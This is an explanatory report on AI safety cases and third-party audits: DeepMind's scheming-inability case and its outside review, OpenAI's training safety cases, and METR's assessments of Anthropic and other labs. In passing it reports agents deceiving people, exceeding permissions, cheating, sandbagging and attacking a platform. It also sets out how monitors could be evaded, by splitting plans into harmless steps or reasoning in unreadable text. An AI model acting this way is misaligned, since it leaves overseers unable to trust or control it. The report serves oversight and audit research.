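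H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The argument is that the model would need both abilities to cause the harm and lacks at least one, so it can't cause the harm. This reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

DeepMind supported the necessity premise by comparing AI to human staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus that an AI would need awareness.

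Behavioural tests supported the inability premise. In the five stealth tests, for example, the model had to hide the traces of its actions or phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. In most of the eleven awareness tests, it had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

The case seems to have some redundancy, because lacking either ability would be enough. Suppose DeepMind has a 10% chance of being wrong about stealth and a 10% chance of being wrong about awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance that it is wrong about both is only 1%. But the errors may share a cause. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately failed them could produce both errors, and the chance could then be close to 10%. Redundancy also doesn't help if the necessity premise is false. If harm doesn't require both abilities, the conclusion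 fails even if every test result is right.

### How the outsiders reviewed it

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports.

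The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then reviewed the argument's logic, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also built its own model of the system, worked out how the system could cause harm, and graded the evidence.

Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, publishing its tests and admitting many weaknesses. DeepMind had already named ten of the 20 defeaters they list. They also say that many of the problems were obvious on first reading, at least once the reviewers pooled their notes, so a much shorter review might have caught a good share of them.

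The choice of method calls for some caution because one of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and the reviewers counted departures from CAE conventions as faults. One convention discourages arguments of the form "either this or that is missing", because authors often need both parts to be confident enough. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but DeepMind's use of "or" was logically sound. The objections that would hold under any method are more damaging.

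### What the system was, and what counted as severe

DeepMind's top claim was a template stating that a model X, even if misaligned, could not do severe harm in a deployment Y. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell what X and Y were. X might be only the language model, or it might also include the software that runs the model as an agent, along with its memory, tools and safeguards. Y was an "internal deployment", which could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Chrome and Android.

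To continue the assessment, the reviewers drew up their own model of the system, with eleven components. These include the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the monitors. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

This matters for the argument because the rest of the system can supply what the bare model lacks. A model doesn't need to work out where it is running if its prompt contains that information. It may not need much stealth if the surrounding software breaks a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. The bank could have the same problem if its settings files described how the gate works.

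DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the case either. In another paper it described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that cost $5 billion would be severe under the reviewers' definition but fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Unless the case defines the term, readers who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the claim is true.

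The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. DeepMind's argument covered harm through scheming, but the claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. DeepMind worded the claim more strongly than its abstract, using "could not" where the abstract described models as "almost certainly incapable". Barrett and colleagues recommend either narrowing the claim or arguing for the rest of it.

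DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but gave no measurable sign that would end the case early. During that time, DeepMind would be trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding what people think. Barrett and colleagues note that stealth and deception rely on the same skills. The review took three months, so even if it had started the day DeepMind finished the case, only about a month of the four would have remained when the reviewers reported.

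### Whether severe harm needs stealth

Barrett and colleagues argued against the necessity premise by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the UK economy alone at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. In both cases, without anyone having to hide anything, one change got past ordinary controls at a company where a single change could do enormous damage.

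The CrowdStrike accident is a good counter-example to the broad claim under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. The Knight Capital accident is not, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither accident would count under OpenAI's definition.

Both examples are weaker against the narrower argument about scheming, because the engineers at CrowdStrike made an honest mistake and a model that set out to cause harm might behave differently. Still, a deliberately harmful change can look exactly like a careless one. If reviewers let a careless change through, a model could get the same change through on purpose without much skill at concealment. DeepMind would need evidence about how often Google's reviewers catch dangerous changes of either sort, and Barrett and colleagues found no such evidence in the case.

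The reviewers mention a better example only briefly, in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after Jérôme Kerviel, a fairly junior trader, built up huge unauthorised positions and concealed them with fictitious trades. He acted covertly and under ordinary oversight, as DeepMind's argument requires, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. His junior position weakens the possible reply that he was an exceptionally skilled deceiver. DeepMind could more plausibly reply that even this loss doesn't "significantly harm humanity", but the dispute would then again depend on the missing definition of that phrase.

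The case for awareness was also weak. One of the two papers that DeepMind cited as expert consensus describes how a model might deceive its overseers by reasoning about its situation. It supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other paper also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model that learns the wrong goal and pursues it openly. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the sources show awareness to be relevant to safety and a matter of degree. The sources don't establish a level below which a model is harmless.

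### Grading the evidence

To judge the test results, the reviewers used confirmation theory. For a claim C and evidence E, they asked whether E would be more likely if C were true than if it were false. The ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Suppose a model that lacks real-world stealth has a 95% chance of failing DeepMind's tests. If a model that does have it would fail them only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and a reader who started with even odds should become 95% confident that the model lacks stealth. But if the tests are so narrow that a stealthy model would also fail them 60% of the time, the ratio is about 1.6, and the same reader should be only 61% confident. The model's score is identical in both cases.

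Barrett and colleagues reported grades in words rather than publishing figures of this kind, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too closely related.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
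| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The grades are lower for transfer, the step from the tests to deployment. The results are decent evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't reliably do the tasks DeepMind set, but much weaker evidence that it would lack the same abilities with tools, memory and weeks of accumulated information.

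Barrett and colleagues also counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. Nine measured essentially one ability, noticing that a configuration file was blocking the task and changing it. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. If each independent test favoured DeepMind's claim by 1.5 to 1, eleven would together favour it by about 86 to 1, but three would favour it by only 3.4 to 1. A reader who began with even odds would be 99% confident in the claim after eleven such tests and 77% confident after three.

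A model could also fail the configuration tests because it gave up too early or handled its tools badly. Each test took place in a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds up over many conversations.

The reviewers thought that the stealth tests of covering tracks and evading a monitor gave real support to DeepMind's claim. They gave little weight to a test of long-term rule breaking, because a stealthy model could fail it just by planning poorly. In another test, models tried to influence people's decisions and succeeded unnoticed 35% to 56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues counted this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, but said the test measures persuasion more than stealth. The result seems more useful as evidence about the human overseers who were supposed to notice the influence.

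### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. Writing one doesn't require showing that the system is dangerous.

The reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests can't establish that a model lacks an ability. DeepMind acknowledged that models might sandbag but offered no argument for ruling it out. The tests also record only what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. The reviewers think that no amount of black-box testing can provide the assurance needed for such a high-stakes decision. Littlewood and Strigini's work on very reliable software supports this view.

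The reviewers go too far when they list the lack of a "proof" that the model wasn't sandbagging as a gap. Nobody can supply such a proof today, as the auditing games on sandbagging showed, so the same objection would defeat every case that relies on tests. It would be fairer to ask which checks DeepMind made. In those games, for example, brief training on correct answers exposed one sandbagging model, and according to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind used no such technique.

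The counter-case on human oversight is stronger. DeepMind assumed that people would supervise an AI at least as well as they supervise one another, but didn't say who would review its work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut it down. An AI can produce more code than anyone can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right, and companies save money by checking less. If the model also writes code for the monitors that watch it, the oversight is no longer independent of the model. DeepMind had raised several of these points but hadn't resolved them.

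In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers object that DeepMind offered evidence only about the product. In aviation or nuclear power, a company must also show that it controls changes, protects its test equipment, employs competent people and gives someone the authority to stop a release. Without these safeguards, a sound result for one version may not apply to the version staff use a month later, and a model that works inside the company might even alter the software that tests it. It is fair to demand this of a company making a decision, although good procedures wouldn't make up for tests that measure the wrong thing.

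### A decision or a research exercise

It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide anything. DeepMind cited it in the information sheet published with Gemini 2.5 Pro and stated there that the model didn't reach the level that would trigger an alert. But DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the case had contributed to the deployment decision or was only research, and they held it to the standard appropriate to a decision.

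If DeepMind's published argument was research, some of the review's criticisms matter much less, because a research paper doesn't need a log of every hazard, a numerical risk target or a list of who can switch the model off. The gap between the broad claim and the narrow argument, the similarity of the nine tests and the missing evidence about oversight would still be faults. Either way, the review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, only that DeepMind's argument didn't settle whether it was safe.

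### The dispute over the method

Critics of safety cases worry more about how writing one affects its author than about faults in a particular argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns of confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and will tend to overlook or explain away anything that contradicts it.

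The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who worked on the case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser for approving work it hadn't checked properly. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases like this, which only confirm what everyone already believes.

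Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related objection to safety cases for frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues, also AI researchers, worry that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing case.

Defenders reply that a written argument exposes assumptions that a list of test scores would hide, and the Gemini review supports them. DeepMind's conclusion depended on a claim about how well companies oversee their staff, and outsiders could cite CrowdStrike against that claim only because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had published only the model's scores on 16 tests, the claim would not have appeared.

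The Nimrod example is also less damaging to the method than it first appears, because Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Feakins and colleagues argue that Greenblatt's complaint applies to cases that developers write after the fact, whereas safety engineers use a case to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They also reject Bowen and colleagues' description, since the Ministry of Defence expects its suppliers to manage safety for the whole life of a system.

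Both sides have a point, because a written argument makes it possible to find a bad assumption, but someone with the skill and motive still has to look for it. The Nimrod's nominally independent adviser failed to do so. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which is probably a large part of why they found so much.

It is less clear how to make this attitude routine. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace the safety case with a "risk case", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. In an influential early paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered risk cases and rejected them. A counter-case is more modest because its author only has to find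 a step in the safety case that doesn't hold, and doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the system is.

### Proposals for reform

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method. Most AI safety cases justify releasing a system that the developer has already built. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI safety cases to cover design choices too, such as what to leave out of the training data, or whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read. They also want safety cases to explain how the evidence supports the claims. One published template gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument linking the two.

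Lee and colleagues doubt that methods from traditional engineering can carry over so directly. An aircraft engineer works from a precise specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A developer can record every decision it made about training data and still not know what the model will do. So the decisions that Feakins and colleagues want in the case would be weaker evidence for a language model than for a jet engine, though a reviewer could still use them to decide where to look for trouble.

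Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for common problems in AI. One is for systems with no agreed standard of correct behaviour, where whoever writes the assurance case argues that the AI adds no more risk than whatever it replaces. The bank could claim that its agent causes no more unapproved changes than human programmers do. That is easier to test than a claim of absolute safety, but it gives little assurance if the programmers were careless. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

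They also want live monitoring data to update the case. This matters most to companies that build on someone else's model, because the supplier can change it without notice. A case linked to live data could alert the bank's risk committee the morning after such a change, long before an annual review would.

Templates could bring back the problem Haddon-Cave described, since an author can fill in every box without thinking about the system. Feakins and colleagues object to other researchers' suggestion that safety arguments could become fixed standards, arguing that a safety case should fit its setting. Templates are probably most useful as a list of questions an author would otherwise forget, provided a reviewer still checks the answers.

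Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers name in each case the decision it supports, the exact version and setting, the weakest parts of the argument, and the changes that would invalidate it. Developers should also give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence and tell the public that such evidence exists. The company should sign as author, rather than individual employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release and reviewers are uncomfortable criticising named people.

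### Safety cases before training

These proposals mostly concern the point when a developer deploys a finished model, but a model can do damage before then. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system reinforces whatever earned a high score.

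OpenAI says these documents would ideally amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

The guidelines require evidence about how the training discourages bad behaviour, how securely OpenAI contains the model, and how well it monitors the model's actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should measure how often models recognise tests and set a level at which the training run can't go ahead. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use, so they would give the bank no direct assurance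 about its agent.

OpenAI has tried to counter confirmation bias. Bu Shuqing (2026) describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its case, another team member looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

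This answers several of the criticisms of DeepMind's case. The documents support a definite decision, named people are responsible for it, and there is a rule for when the case stops being valid. It also partly meets the demand by Feakins and colleagues for safety arguments that begin before a model is finished. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

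By 18 November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release to customers. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it thinks frontier models should have no live internet access at that stage. A case built on containment has an advantage over DeepMind's, because engineers can attack a barrier directly instead of inferring what a model cannot do. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out, which tests the barrier against the abilities it has to withstand.

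The dissenting report may be the weakest of the new checks, because its author works for the same company and shares many of its assumptions. DeepMind's researchers had already identified half of the defeaters listed in the outside review, mostly doubts about the tests and about comparing AI with human staff. The outside reviewers added that the claim was broader than the argument supported, and that the tests covered only one part of the system people would use. An internal dissenter could easily miss such faults, so finding them depends heavily on what OpenAI lets its auditors see.

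## Audits carried out inside AI companies

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from a published argument. But since October 2025, METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, has read AI companies' confidential evidence, tested their unreleased models and interviewed their staff. The companies decided what METR could see, and usually had a say in what it could publish.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

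Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same would hold for future models within a stated scope. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

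In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It published two reviews, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic had not yet published the revision, so readers of the second review could not compare the two. METR promised another review if changes in the final text affected its opinions.

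METR supplemented Anthropic's evidence with its own estimate of the model's time horizon and early results from evaluations it had not released. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, published in May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D). But it rejected much of Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about use of Opus 4.6. METR reports that it also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

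| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's view |
|---|---|
| The report summarises the survey correctly | Disputed: Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative one |
| The survey is good evidence that the risk is low | Disputed: the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately |
| The danger comes from fully automated research | Disputed: AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it |
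| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Accepted, on other evidence |

To see how much the miscount could matter, suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company reports 20 noes, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who think the model could do their job is 14%. The limit is 15% if the company leaves out the blank, and about 22% if the missing employee would have said yes. The miscount matters less than the small sample, because even 20 correctly counted noes would leave room for one employee in seven to disagree. None of these figures measures whether the employees are right about the model.

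Still, a miscount is a reason to check how carefully a company handled the rest of its evidence. Outsiders can rarely catch this kind of error unless the company shows them the answers it summarized.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a major field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have used it when deciding whether to release the model, and releasing a more dangerous model and waiting to see what happens could be disastrous.

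### Assessing four companies together

A review of one company's risk report covers only the questions the company chose to address. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. An assessment timed to a model's public release can come too late, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

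METR tried this approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies also answered METR's questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

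METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and companies' accounts of their own use of agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

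METR's evidence on motive came partly from incidents that companies had reported to it privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks that measure a model's tendencies.

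To assess opportunity, METR looked at how companies monitor their agents. One of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and had got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Unlike the researcher, who could plan privately, current models do their hard thinking in text that a company can read. METR thinks Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if the company had also monitored the researcher's notes, so METR judged that it would be very hard for a current model to get past the monitors. This conclusion holds only as long as models need to reason in readable text and companies monitor that text.

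METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR's assessment covered only agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company, according to its announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* notes that the assessment excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. The assessment has little bearing on the bank's gate, because the developers monitored the agents METR studied, whereas the bank monitors its own agent.

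METR was unusually open about the terms it had accepted. Any company could have left the project without METR telling anyone, if it did so before approving the release of its non-public information. Companies could also redact this information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question, partly to preserve its working relationships. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

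Because companies could leave the assessment without public notice, its results could have made the industry look safer than it was. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth started and left. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they had that right for some of METR's earlier reports. METR says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

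### Measuring the pace of Anthropic's research

METR published two more reports about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. For one of them, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, details of its training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and statistics on how much code its staff produced. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics by agreement, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR considered relevant.

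METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this very uncertain.

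Outsiders would struggle to reach this result from released models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at those could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Claude Mythos appeared. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR could include three newer models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

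Staff gave a far higher figure than METR's. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Suppose half the time on a research project goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The project as a whole then goes

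1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate and still fit METR's estimate. But employees may also be poor judges of their own productivity.

METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The material that Anthropic withheld might have changed its view again.

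The public could check even less, because METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could describe its access in general terms, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. But Scripps News reported that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

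The other November report reviewed what Anthropic had said about automated R&D in its August risk report. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other confidential data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's estimate of two does not by itself show this, because Anthropic compared its research with how it would go without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, when staff already had some help from AI.

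METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues devised the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell how much an auditor had relied on the company's word.

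| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; the auditor speaks mainly about a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Still less, across the full range of systems and processes, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
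| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor about something important | Not yet |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Some of its many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

METR's Frontier Risk Report falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It assessed whole companies and used a lot of non-public information, but parts of its argument depended on what the companies said. For example, METR thought that a model's reasoning text was worth monitoring partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the model to make that text look legible. An auditor aiming for a higher level would want to confirm that claim from the training records.

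For AAL-4, the auditor would also need to know that those records were complete. If a company had trained a more capable model on undisclosed machines, an auditor could examine every file received and still reach the wrong conclusion. To rule this out, the auditor would need an independent way to account for the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research on making the higher levels practical.

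### When a finding should expire

An auditor can describe a company only as it was during the audit, even after verifying every claim. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because attackers find new methods and developers change the model. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest.

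Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited its newest model once a year would leave about two in three releases unaudited. METR's Frontier Risk Report appeared nine weeks after its assessment period ended, and by October Anthropic alone had trained three more models.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments, for example, could expire when a company starts using a model that can reason about hard problems without readable text. A fixed expiry date would be simple, but it could come too late for a finding about a model and needlessly early for one about a board. Brundage and colleagues also want thorough periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious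 incident, and automated checks on whatever changes quickly.

Gomez and colleagues think a company's internal auditors could do much of the frequent checking. Internal auditors report directly to the board, and the company can give them wide access without disclosing secrets to outsiders. They are also less independent than external auditors, so Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists. This could help a board a great deal, but the public would still need an outsider to confirm that the internal auditors were doing their job.

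### Who controls what auditors publish

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published with that document, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract.

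The company's approval right didn't prevent METR from reporting that Sol cheated unusually often. Such a right can still influence a report even if the company rejects nothing, because an assessor may leave out a sentence that it expects to cause trouble. Companies have agreed to different terms for other assessments.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning text and non-public information from four companies | No company approval, but companies could redact their own non-public information |
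| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher from each, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices | A broad public summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose on their own |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six employees, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly |
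| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence behind them |

Redwood and METR gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

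Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators the most freedom of the four. CNA reports that the METR employees have office space and company hardware, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. This arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

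METR's November report on the pace of research was heavily redacted, but it had begun earlier under a separate agreement, so these terms didn't apply to it. The redactions aren't evidence that Anthropic has broken its promise to keep them narrow, but they suggest that the two sides could disagree about what counts as narrow.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in September 2026 that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which will work on a different question. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

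Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and hopes to return in early 2027 to study how the results affect release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

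ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised the assessors "deep access", including to source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and discussions with staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve members of the research teams and choose which employees they meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other accounts also describe these restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

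In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but says they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors won't have access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none of the assessments directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that this is only a first phase, and that the industry has not yet agreed on norms for such work.

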